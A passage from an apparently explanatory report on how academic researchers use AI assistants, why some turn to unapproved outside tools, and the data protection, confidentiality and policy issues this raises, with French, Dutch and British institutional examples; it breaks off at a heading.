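If researchers mostly needed help with prose, a somewhat weaker assistant might serve them well. The best evidence that they do comes from *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million research messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the shares as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication.

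All three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor, and two also have university posts. The scientists had applied for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a plan that gives them free access to OpenAI's advanced models, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, also reports the criticism that nobody could check by hand how software had categorised the messages, because the team protected privacy by not reading them.

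People on the special plan had free access to some of the strongest models available and still used them mainly to read and write. This pattern does not seem limited to the plan, since Axios reported from an earlier OpenAI study that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT mostly for writing and communication, and least for analysis and calculation.

Still, the number of messages sent for a task is a poor measure of how much the task matters. A scientist may send ten messages to fix one paragraph and a single message to start an analysis that runs for an hour. Liao and colleagues also asked 251 participants how long work of the same quality would take without AI. According to 智东西, they estimated that software and coding would take 2.83 times as long, and research administration 1.35 times. On those figures, an hour of AI-assisted coding saves about 1 hour 50 minutes, while an hour of assisted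 administration saves about 20 minutes. A minority of messages could therefore produce most of the benefit.

Reading and writing tasks are not always easy either. Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after 38% of writing requests, compared with 34% for both software and analysis. Some of these follow-ups are ordinary redrafting, which a better model would not eliminate. But Liao and colleagues also found that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Judging whether a paper's method supports its conclusion takes more expertise than making a sentence clearer, though both count as reading or writing.

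About 45% of those surveyed named the time spent checking and correcting answers as a difficulty with advanced models, more than named any other. A researcher with a weaker approved tool may well have more to correct, and could lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Where a weaker tool costs more

Researchers who use Claude have different habits from those in the OpenAI study. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in the main Claude product and 48.1% in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their working time on data analysis.

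All of these sessions took place on consumer plans in August and September 2026, so they are more relevant to outside use than messages from OpenAI's special plan. They do not show whether the employers objected or had provided another tool. They also do not show whether scientists in general use AI more for prose or for data, because the two companies counted different units and people who want a coding agent may choose Claude.

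EconoTimes also reports that tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's ratings of AI capability appeared about twice as often in Claude sessions as researchers' working time would predict, and four times as often in Claude Code. We would expect this if researchers choose AI for the jobs it does well. However, Anthropic made both the ratings and the product, and some of the pattern could arise because data is easier to give to an AI for some tasks, such as spreadsheet analysis, than for others, such as fieldwork.

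A randomised trial provides stronger evidence that access to an agent changes what researchers do. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of Claude Code. They became more likely than the control group to use AI for data cleaning (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%). After the free months ended, 31% paid for an agent.

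The trial compared an agent with whatever the control group already used, which is close to the choice a researcher with an approved chatbot faces. After six months, the group with Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers.

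Mathematical proof may depend even more on the model. A draft paragraph that is 90% right is still useful, but one false step can invalidate a proof, and finding it may take longer than starting again. OpenAI's science page features a physics project in which GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea into a detailed proof. A mathematician who has only GPT-4.1 at work would be unlikely to get comparable help, even with careful prompting.

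The gap also matters more when nobody else on the project can check the answer. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examined statements of who did what in 117,211 papers in the journal PLOS ONE. After ChatGPT's release, fewer authors took part in each task than earlier trends predicted, and individual authors did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in newly formed teams. The timing does not prove that AI caused it. But if researchers now ask an assistant for help that a colleague used to give, a weak tool's mistakes are less likely to be noticed.

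### What seven hours a week can explain

Researchers believe that AI saves them a lot of time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, and most of that time went back into research.

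At that rate, someone who avoided AI altogether during a six-month approval process would give up about 180 hours, or more than four working weeks, so people understandably do not wait. But the estimate comes from the scientists themselves, and most of the authors work for a company that sells AI. When 许 reported similar estimates from the OpenAI survey, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objected that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

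The seven hours also compare using AI with using none, so they don't measure how much time a researcher who already has an approved assistant would gain from an outside one. If the outside tool saved 10% more time, the gain would be about 40 minutes a week. That might not justify putting confidential data at risk, but many people would consider it enough reason to use the tool for harmless text.

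Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists spend substantial time verifying AI output and have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A faster assistant will not help much if a laboratory already has more hypotheses than it can test.

### Access, habit and other reasons

Some researchers are not given an approved tool. At Michigan, part-time staff cannot use Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the university's platform, and doctoral students who are not full-time employees appear to be excluded too. The CNRS laboratory described earlier has university employees who cannot use Emmy. If one member of a project lacks access, the group may move its shared work to a tool that everyone can use.

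Habit probably matters more than surveys suggest, because people seldom give it as a reason. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, and CNRS began presenting Emmy to staff in December 2025. By then, a CNRS researcher could have spent three years collecting prompts and saved conversations in a personal account. Reluctance to change tools also appears in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), where scientists who program but had not adopted AI cited satisfaction with their existing tools more often than the time needed to learn a new one. The same reluctance can keep researchers on ChatGPT once they are used to it.

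Not knowing about the approved tool has a similar effect. Argonne told staff about Argo through announcements, emails and events, all of which a busy scientist can miss. An unfamiliar name may add to the problem, since a CNRS researcher who likes Le Chat might not realise that Emmy is a version of it. In a 2024 survey by the Max Planck Society and Fraunhofer, lack of knowledge was among the main barriers to using AI, along with legal uncertainty and data protection (Max Planck Society, 2025). Concerns about the law and data protection should lead researchers to prefer an approved tool, provided that they know it exists.

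Cost can push researchers toward outside tools or toward the ones their employer provides. Free consumer accounts need no budget, and administrators in *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (2026) gave free alternatives, along with niche needs, as reasons for recommending unlicensed apps to instructors. Strong models usually cost money, which should make an employer's licence attractive, but 38% of EDUCAUSE's respondents named lack of budget as a challenge for AI at work, and some complained of unequal access based on price.

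Providers can bypass the employer by giving their best tools directly to researchers. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), the first call drew more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, and the company chose the first 10,000 by lottery. This demand is good evidence that researchers want advanced models when price is no obstacle. The offer also causes confusion, because a plan "for academic researchers" sounds official, but researchers apply to OpenAI themselves, so the account may still be an outside tool.

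Competition adds pressure even where the benefits are uncertain. Anthropic found that regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. Those who had adopted agents by choice produced more research than those who had not, while the randomly chosen group did not produce more papers. Productive people may just adopt new tools earlier. But a junior researcher who needs a permanent job sees only that colleagues with agents publish more, and will find it hard to wait for the IT department to approve one. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that researchers at leading universities were 40% more likely than others to use coding agents, so the pressure may be greatest there.

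There is little direct evidence that researchers use outside tools to avoid monitoring by their employer, though they would have some grounds for concern. Argo did not store what people wrote, but it recorded their usernames, when they used it and how long their requests were. The product manager who used ChatGPT despite a ban called the ban "a control thing", which sounds more like resentment than fear of surveillance. Michigan's respondents rated the university's tools higher on privacy than commercial ones.

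Monitoring may matter more for tasks that are forbidden in any tool. 许 reports that over a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used AI to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or ban. A reviewer who breaks a journal's rules this way has a good reason to avoid a university-managed account, and improving the approved model would not change that.

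## What happens to research data entered into an outside tool?

When a researcher puts a file into a personal AI assistant account, the university loses control of that copy. The provider stores it, may let staff or contractors read it, and may train later models on it. If the researcher deletes the file, the provider usually removes it within about a month. An institutional licence improves most of these terms and includes a contract that European law requires, but it cannot replace permission from the people or companies the data came from.

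### From upload to deletion

When a researcher uploads an interview transcript to a personal ChatGPT account, encryption protects the file in transit, but OpenAI has to decrypt it before a model can process it. OpenAI then stores it on its own systems and those of its service providers, "in the US and around the world". A university that buys a licence can negotiate over where its data is stored.

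According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the conversation, in a part of the account named Library. Deleting the conversation does not delete the saved file, so a researcher who deletes the chat may wrongly believe that the uploaded file is gone. Files in a project stay until someone deletes the file or the project. In a ChatGPT Edu workspace, the university's own retention policy also applies to saved files.

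People may read the transcript too. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open consumers' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and improve its models. Opting out of training prevents only the last of these. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents to show that people do read users' prompts to improve the models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) indicates how many people do this work. Reviewers have a duty of confidentiality and OpenAI logs their access, so the transcript is far less exposed than if it were published. But their reading it would still break a promise to a participant that only the research team would see the interview. OpenAI asks consumers not to enter sensitive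 information they would not want anyone to review.

If training is on, the transcript may also be used to train a later model. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it predicts text better. The model does not keep the transcript as a document, but it can memorise fragments. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models reproduced personal details from their training data. A passage that occurs once in the training data is much less likely to reappear than one copied across hundreds of websites, so any single transcript will probably never resurface, but the researcher cannot take it back if it does.

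The terms that apply to Claude depend on the account a researcher logs in with. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the choice about whether data is used for training covers Free, Pro and Max accounts, including when they are used with Claude Code. Claude for Education and the API come under separate commercial terms. Two colleagues could therefore run Claude Code on the same project folder, one under consumer terms and the other under the university's.

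*ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a newer use of the data, advertising, which OpenAI added to its European privacy policy in August 2026. On the Free and Go plans, personalised adverts can draw on earlier chats if the user consents, while generic adverts use the context of the current chat and do not require consent. OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers. Even so, a researcher who enters a patient interview on a free plan could see adverts chosen because of what the patient said, a use that no participant agreed to.

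When a researcher deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account. That process hides the account holder, but it may not work as well for a research participant whose life story is in the chat. A temporary chat avoids some of these problems because OpenAI does not train on it and keeps a copy for at most 30 days. It is the safest setting in a consumer account, but OpenAI still receives the data.

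Licensed customers have more control over retention, though providers can change what they offer. According to 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), from 9 June 2026 Anthropic required business customers who wanted its strongest models to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. This applied even to customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic wanted the data for security, because an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request that each look harmless until someone compares them. In August, after OpenAI previewed a system that would retain nothing, Anthropic said that customers could hold the 30 days of data in their own cloud. A university that negotiated zero retention in 2025 should check whether it still applies to the models its staff use now.

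### When a court wants the chats

In 2025 a court in New York made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the chats as possible evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of the API. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, or API customers with zero-retention agreements. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. In October OpenAI was still storing some data from April to September, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

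The court order exempted Edu, which is good evidence for the value of an institutional licence. The order did apply to Team, which OpenAI has since renamed Business, even though Team also had training off by default. Laboratories that buy their own group subscription may therefore not get the same protection as they would under an institutional licence.

The publishers later obtained some chats. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million logs. OpenAI had offered to search for chats involving the publishers' work, but the court rejected this, so the sample can include chats about anything. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards the court relied on: a sample instead of all the tens of billions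 of logs, de-identification, and an order restricting how the parties may use the material. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The risk to any one chat is small. If OpenAI held 20 billion logs and drew 20 million at random, each log would have a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample. If a researcher had discussed 40 transcripts in 40 separate chats, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be about 4%. Most researchers would not think to mention this risk on a consent form.

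### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. The United Kingdom has kept a very similar law. *GenAI and Data Governance for Researchers*, British guidance from the Institute for Research Software dated November 2026, explains that uploading data to an AI tool counts as processing it, and also as sharing it if the tool runs on external servers. The law therefore applies from the moment of upload, even if nothing leaks.

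Under the GDPR, the university is normally the controller of the data in a university study, because it decides how to use them. A provider that handles the data on the university's behalf is a processor, and the two must have a contract. The contract must require the processor to follow the university's instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, get permission before bringing in subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. An institutional licence normally includes these terms.

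When a researcher enters data through a personal account, the provider makes its own decisions about using the data for training and review. Legally, the researcher has probably passed the data to a second controller, which is much harder to justify than using a processor.

The university also needs a lawful basis for each use of the data. For research, many European universities rely on a task in the public interest rather than on consent. That basis can cover analysing interviews for a study, but it is unlikely to cover a company's use of the same interviews to improve a commercial product. Participants also sign a separate consent form for ethical reasons, and the university must honour its terms whichever legal basis it uses.

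Health data need further justification. The GDPR treats them as a "special category", like data on ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and prohibits their use unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Scientific research can be another, if the law provides for it and the university has suitable safeguards. A regulator would be unlikely to accept a postdoc's private ChatGPT subscription as a suitable safeguard.

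Participants must also be told who receives their data. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the organisation that collects the data must inform people, as Constantin notes in discussing OpenAI's contractors. For research interviews, that organisation is the university, which cannot tell participants about a recipient if it does not know that a member of staff has sent data to one.

Transfers outside Europe need a legal mechanism, such as an official decision that the destination protects data adequately or standard contract clauses. A provider may have such arrangements for its own customers' data. But the university must be able to show that its transfers are lawful, and when a researcher uses a personal account, the university has no record of the transfer and no contract covering it.

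The university has to report certain breaches. A personal data breach includes unauthorised disclosure and accidental loss, so uploading interviews to a private account can qualify even if nobody hacks it. As data controller, the university has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The university can't make either decision if the researcher deletes the chat without reporting the upload.

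The university is generally accountable to regulators and participants for all this, because the researcher was working on its behalf. It may discipline the researcher, especially if it had given clear instructions. A researcher who used the interviews for a private purpose, such as a side business, could also become legally responsible as a controller.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on the type of data. Under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, a hospital or other covered body needs a "business associate agreement", which consumer accounts do not include, before a vendor handles identifiable patient information for it. HIPAA does not cover all health information. If a sociologist interviews people about their illnesses without involving a hospital or insurer, the main constraints are likely to be the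 ethics approval, the consent form and state law.

FERPA covers student records and generally requires consent before a university discloses identifiable ones. A university can share them without consent with a contractor that works under its direct control, but it is hard to claim such control over a company whose only contract is with an individual researcher.

The rules for controlled-access genomic data are stricter. Researchers who obtain such data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) agree not to pass them to anyone outside the approved project. Since January 2025, NIH has also expected new users to keep the data on systems that meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. Uploading the data to a personal chatbot account would break both conditions. In 2025, NIH also told researchers not to share generative models they had trained on controlled-access data, because a model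 might reveal the data.

### Forty interview transcripts

Suppose a postdoc at a European university has interviewed 40 people about living with a chronic illness. The consent form promises that "only researchers at the university" will have access. The transcripts are about 8,000 words each, or 320,000 in total. The university's approved assistant can process about 95,000 words at a time, which is 11 transcripts. A personal account offers a context window large enough for all 40, so the postdoc uploads them there and asks for the main themes.

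The upload breaks the promise to all 40 people, even if the summary is excellent and nobody at the provider opens the files. It also leaves most of the GDPR's requirements unmet, because there is no data-processing contract with the provider, no exception that clearly covers sharing the health data, no notice to participants, and no documented basis for sending the interviews abroad.

Before deleting anything, the postdoc should write down which files went into which account, on what date and with what settings, because the university will need these facts and OpenAI cannot restore a deleted chat. The postdoc should then call the university's data protection officer the same day. The postdoc can then switch off training and delete the chat, checking Library and any projects for extra copies. If training was on for a week, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to tell whether the company trained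 on the transcripts.

The data protection officer has to assess the risk to participants. One contractor bound by confidentiality who might have read an interview is a smaller risk than a public link to the chat. But the data are health details about 40 people, so the university may well notify the regulator. The ethics committee should hear about it too, because the study no longer matches what the committee approved.

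Using the approved assistant from the start would have solved the contract problem, but not necessarily the consent problem. A processor acts for the university, so a lawyer might argue that the data never left the university. A participant who read "only researchers at the university" could reasonably disagree. The Institute for Research Software advises researchers not to use AI if the original ethical approval did not include it. On that advice, the postdoc would need to go back to the ethics committee whichever tool they chose.

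The postdoc could contact participants again, explain which tool the project would use, and ask for permission. If 33 of the 40 agree, the assistant can help with those 33 transcripts and the postdoc can read the other seven without it. The postdoc could also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on the university's own computers. This keeps the interviews inside the university, though the ethics committee may still want to approve the method.

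### Does removing the names help?

Removing names from an interview transcript reduces the harm if it leaks, but rarely makes the interview anonymous. Replacing each name with a code only pseudonymises the data, and the Institute for Research Software stresses that pseudonymised data are still personal data.

The bigger difficulty is that people describe themselves as they talk. In a hypothetical region of 500,000 adults, if one in 50 is a nurse, there are 10,000 nurses. If one in ten of those nurses is a woman in her early forties, 1,000 remain, and if one in 200 of those women has type 1 diabetes, only five do. A passing remark about twins or a previous career could then identify one of the five to anyone who knows her. The proportions are invented and such traits are not entirely independent, but an hour of conversation usually contains far more than three clues.

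The account provides further clues because it is probably in the postdoc's name, which anyone can use to find the university, the project website and perhaps the clinic that recruited the participants.

In September 2025, the European Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors to a consultancy. The data remained personal for the Board, which held the key, and the Board still had a duty to inform people about recipients. A university that shared coded interviews but kept the list of names would likewise keep its own duties. It would also have a weaker argument than the Board that the recipient could not identify anyone, because long interviews reveal much more about people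 than short comments on a bank.

Truly anonymised data falls outside the GDPR. Anonymising interviews usually means removing places, jobs, dates, family details and unusual events, and perhaps also the material that made the study worthwhile. The consent form might still restrict how the team may use the edited version.

For statistical work, the assistant often doesn't need the real data. The Institute for Research Software suggests sharing only a data dictionary, which describes the variables, or invented mock data. A researcher who wants analysis code can send the column names and ten made-up rows, then run the code on the real file locally. Synthetic data, which preserve statistical patterns from the original, need more care because they can also preserve information about individuals. These methods don't work for finding themes in interviews, because the assistant has to read what people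 said.

### Confidential material that is not about people

Much research data contains nothing personal but is still restricted. A researcher's own unpublished results are the least restricted. No general law stops people from sharing their own findings with a chatbot, although co-authors or an employer may object. Researchers usually worry that a competitor will extract the results from a later model trained on them. This is possible but unlikely, and researchers are probably scooped more often because of careless conference talks.

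Inventions need more caution because disclosure can destroy the right to a patent. In Europe, an invention must be new when the application is filed, and the inventor's own earlier disclosure generally counts against it. American law gives inventors a year to file after they disclose. It is uncertain whether typing an invention into a private chat makes it public. That may depend on whether the provider owes the user confidentiality, which is less clear under consumer terms than under a negotiated contract. A researcher can avoid the question by filing before entering the invention into an outside tool.

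Material from a partner company is often covered by a non-disclosure agreement. If the agreement restricts who may receive the material, uploading it is a breach, and the partner does not need to show that anyone read it. The university usually signed the agreement, so the partner's claim would be against the university. An institutional licence for an AI tool does not automatically solve this, because the partner may not have agreed to that provider receiving the material either. The same problem arises when a researcher uploads a grant application they are assessing, except that the duty of confidentiality is to the funder.

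Uploading research data to an outside tool can be a crime under export control laws. These laws restrict the transfer of military technology and of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Sending technical files to a server abroad can count as an export. Under American rules, so does releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A consumer service that stores content around the world and employs outside reviewers is therefore especially risky for such files. The Institute for Research Software warns that even tools approved by an institution may be unsuitable for export-controlled data.

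### Documented harm

The best-known case of harm to a researcher involved lost work rather than leaked data. In January 2026, *Nature* published an account by Marcel Bucher, a plant scientist at the University of Cologne who had used ChatGPT Plus daily for about two years. Bucher switched off a data-consent setting to see whether all the functions would still work, and the chats and project folders disappeared. They included material for grant applications, publications and teaching. OpenAI could not restore them, though Bucher had partial copies elsewhere.

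Under OpenAI's current published rules, a saved chat stays in a personal account until the user deletes it, so changing a training setting should not remove anything. Whatever went wrong in Bucher's case, a university could not have recovered the work from a personal account. If the folders had held the only copy of participants' data, the loss might also have been a personal data breach.

In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said it had received several breach notifications about employees who had entered personal data into AI chatbots. In one case, an employee of a medical practice had entered patients' medical data, against the practice's rules. The authority's other example came from a telecoms company. Similar breaches very likely happen at universities, but the public would seldom hear of them, because universities report breaches to their regulator and researchers using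 private accounts may not report them at all.

These cases show that people do disclose medical data to chatbots without permission, and the leaked documents Cox obtained show that strangers read some private chats. There seems to be no public case of a research participant suffering identifiable harm because a researcher used a chatbot, or of a model revealing a researcher's unpublished results. Such harm would be hard to trace, so the lack of public cases is only weakly reassuring. But universities' warnings to staff about chatbots would be more convincing if they focused on broken promises and lost files, which have certainly happened, rather than on secrets appearing in a future model's output.

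### SURF's assessments of Copilot

A Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot helps show how far a licence solves these problems. Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, had the consultancy Privacy Company carry out a data protection impact assessment, a structured study of the risks a system creates for people. It covered the paid education licence, which lets Copilot search an institution's internal documents and email.

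In December 2024 SURF, the universities' own cooperative, advised institutions not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot for the time being, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). The advice came after an assessment found four high risks. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) reports that staff and students could use Copilot only if their institution gave permission, which SURF wanted institutions to refuse. SURF considered Copilot unsafe even though Microsoft had offered universities a contract.

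Microsoft then made changes, and SURF revised its advice in September 2025. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks. One medium risk was that Copilot could generate inaccurate or incomplete information about people. The other was that Microsoft kept pseudonymised usage data for 18 months. The nine other risks were low only if each institution took the recommended measures, such as writing a clear policy, blocking access to Bing web search and monitoring the quality of Copilot's output.

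The assessors tested the product themselves as well as using Microsoft's documentation. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that they intercepted its network traffic and found that it sent Microsoft 208 types of usage event. In one test, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same document as the source for all five. A contract cannot prevent this kind of error. Privacy assessments cover accuracy because such errors can create false personal data, for example if Copilot attributes an invented paper to a real scientist.

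A further review in May 2026 left the advice unchanged. Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reports that the same two medium risks remained. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, which presents the result as confirmation that public bodies can use Copilot responsibly. Microsoft also defends keeping diagnostic data for 18 months, saying that the data keep the service secure and working and do not include customers' content. The distinction is fair, since a log of when someone used Copilot reveals much less than an interview transcript, but 18 months of detailed logs can still show a good deal about how an employee works.

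Universities also have to keep track of changes to the products they license. In April 2026 Microsoft announced a setting that would make Anthropic's models available in Copilot for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Tophhie Cloud Blog's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) explains that these models process data outside the "EU Data Boundary", the area within which Microsoft otherwise commits to keeping European customers' data. According to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft stores no customer data outside the boundary and lets administrators change the setting. A university that had told participants their data would stay in Europe would need an administrator to notice the change and turn the setting off.

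An AI assistant connected to a user's email and files carries security risks that an ordinary chatbot does not. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a weakness that could have let an attacker steal sensitive data after a user clicked once, though no theft is known. An attacker who tricks a chatbot can reach only what people have given it, whereas Copilot may be able to search years of email and shared folders. Ng and colleagues found that guidelines from 43 universities covered misuse of data by staff and students in more detail than attacks of this kind.

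Sovereign tools need such checks too. SURF is developing EduGenAI, which gives Dutch institutions access to several models. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) reported 12 known data protection risks. This count is a poor basis for comparison with Copilot, whose updated count was 11, because risks differ in severity. Privacy Company could not yet test how accurately EduGenAI handled personal data.

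SURF describes its assessments as advice and leaves the final decision to its member institutions, which "remain ultimately responsible" (*Balancing big tech demands, community & values*). The University of Twente chose to go ahead with a pilot for 250 staff in September 2026, although SURF still saw some privacy risks. Its chief information security officer, Henk Swaters, said that many people there were already using AI that the university did not provide, and that it was better to offer a safe version than to hold staff back (Kuipers, 2026, *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*).

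## What do universities and research institutes allow and forbid?

Research institutions seldom ban AI assistants altogether. A typical policy lets researchers use them with public information but restricts their use with any other information. Policies differ mainly in whether the IT department, the researcher or the head of a laboratory chooses the tool. Many universities are still writing their first policy.

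### Five kinds of policy

The strictest policies forbid every assistant that is not on a list. CNRS authorises only one, Emmy. In England, the University of York's *Responsible AI Use in Research* is less strict. It says researchers "must use IT approved solutions", but lets them ask IT services about other tools. York prefers Gemini because the university's licence stops Google from training on staff's chats or having people review them. This protection applies only when researchers log in with their university Google account.

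A list of tools is easy to follow, but York's rule treats pasting a published abstract into a personal ChatGPT account the same as pasting in an unpublished manuscript.

Other institutions decide what to allow based on the sensitivity of the data. INRAE and CEA in France do this in quite different ways. The University of Michigan sets such rules for individual models. For example, it bans the use of protected health information in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

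A third kind of policy sets out principles and leaves the choice of tool largely to the researcher. University College Cork's *Principles of Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research* draws on the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity and the European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026). *Core Principles*, from South East Technological University (SETU), also in Ireland, uses the same framework of reliability, honesty, respect and accountability. Because these principles don't name specific products, they still apply when new ones appear. But a postdoc can't easily work out from a general principle such as respect for privacy whether a particular account is safe for interview data.

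Some rules come from departments or laboratories. In November, a laboratory head at the University of British Columbia in Canada published *Generative AI Guidance for the Energy Resources, Development and Environment Laboratory* (Zerriffi, 2026). A laboratory head knows what data the group holds and can give much more specific instructions than a university committee, but cannot waive the university's rules.

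A laboratory can also support members who want to avoid AI. The AI Accountability Lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin that evaluates AI, calls declining to use generative AI "a valid position" in its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026). The group cites environmental harm, labour exploitation and surveillance, but its statement does not forbid members from using AI.

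Some universities have no AI policy. Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of universities report AI use among doctoral students* (2026) describes a survey of 217 European universities in which 38%, or roughly 80, were drawing up their first AI policies and guidelines, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Researchers there still have to follow data protection law and any confidentiality agreements, but must work out for themselves how these apply to an AI assistant.

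### How INRAE's table works

The most detailed of the French texts is *Guide du bon usage des assistants à base d'intelligences artificielles génératives* (Aliouat, Cadiou and colleagues, 2026), which INRAE issued in May. Its central table has a row for each of seven tasks and a column for each of four levels of sensitivity. From least to most sensitive, the levels are public, limited distribution, confidential and restricted distribution. INRAE shares this scale with CNRS and Inria, the French computer science institute.

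Suppose a plant scientist at INRAE wants help turning unpublished field-trial results into an article. The scientist looks in the row for writing scientific articles, under the column for how widely the results can be shared. If they belong under limited distribution, the only tool listed is ARGO, INRAE's own chatbot. If the results were already public, the scientist could choose from six commercial products, including ChatGPT and Perplexity.

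The scientist then has to check for exceptions. Health data, sensitive personal data and data covered by France's rules on protecting scientific and technical assets need specific support, even where a tool appears to be listed for them in the table. No tools are listed for restricted-distribution data, and anyone who has such data must consult INRAE's security and defence officer and its head of IT security.

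INRAE allows researchers to use the code editor Cursor only with its privacy mode switched on, and GitHub Copilot only with a business licence. Under those conditions, they may use both with limited-distribution code as well as public code. INRAE lists Claude Code only for public code.

This level of detail is useful for programming but can be awkward for writing. INRAE lists Claude and Gemini for drafting documents from public data, but not for writing scientific articles from such data. A scientist who used Claude for a public report would have to switch tools to describe the same findings in a journal.

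Most of the guide is advice, and the table summarises "recommended" solutions, so it is unclear whether INRAE forbids a tool missing from the table, such as DeepSeek, or simply doesn't recommend it. Other parts are plainly rules. Aliouat and colleagues strictly forbid staff to put certain personal data in a prompt, including home addresses, CVs, job applications and appraisal interviews. They also tell staff never to use non-public data with free online services or most paid ones.

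INRAE tells users that they alone are legally responsible for what they produce with AI and for following the rules on its use. This may make users more careful, but INRAE still has its own duties under data protection law.

### CEA's simpler division

CEA's draft charter of March 2026 adds a fifth level, classified defence information, and distinguishes only between internal services and internet services. Its table allows internet services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat to receive public information and forbids them for every other level.

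At CEA, the plant scientist would have to use an internal service for the unpublished results, probably Maïa, the general platform. CEA permits limited-distribution information on its internal services, but staff must check each tool's conditions of use before entering confidential or restricted-distribution material. Classified information is banned from the ordinary internal network, and CEA's military division has a separate system for it, called Scott.ia.

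CEA's division should stay current longer than INRAE's table, because the existing rule covers any new internet assistant from the day it launches. But it also rules out good commercial tools for a lot of ordinary work. A CEA programmer could not use Cursor on limited-distribution code, even in privacy mode, whereas an INRAE programmer could. The draft therefore depends heavily on Maïa being good enough for such work.

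CEA also warns that pieces of public information can become sensitive when a user combines them. For example, an engineer might ask an assistant about a published alloy, then a supplier's catalogue, then the safety rules for a particular type of building. The engineer could correctly classify each item as public, but the questions together could still reveal an unannounced project.

The draft separates directives, such as keeping non-public information off internet services, from recommendations, such as preferring French or European products. CEA would also let staff use its internal tools to help evaluate tenders, job applications and research projects. A CEA scientist reviewing proposals for ANR could not rely on this permission, because ANR forbids its reviewers to use any assistant for evaluation.

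### York and Liverpool

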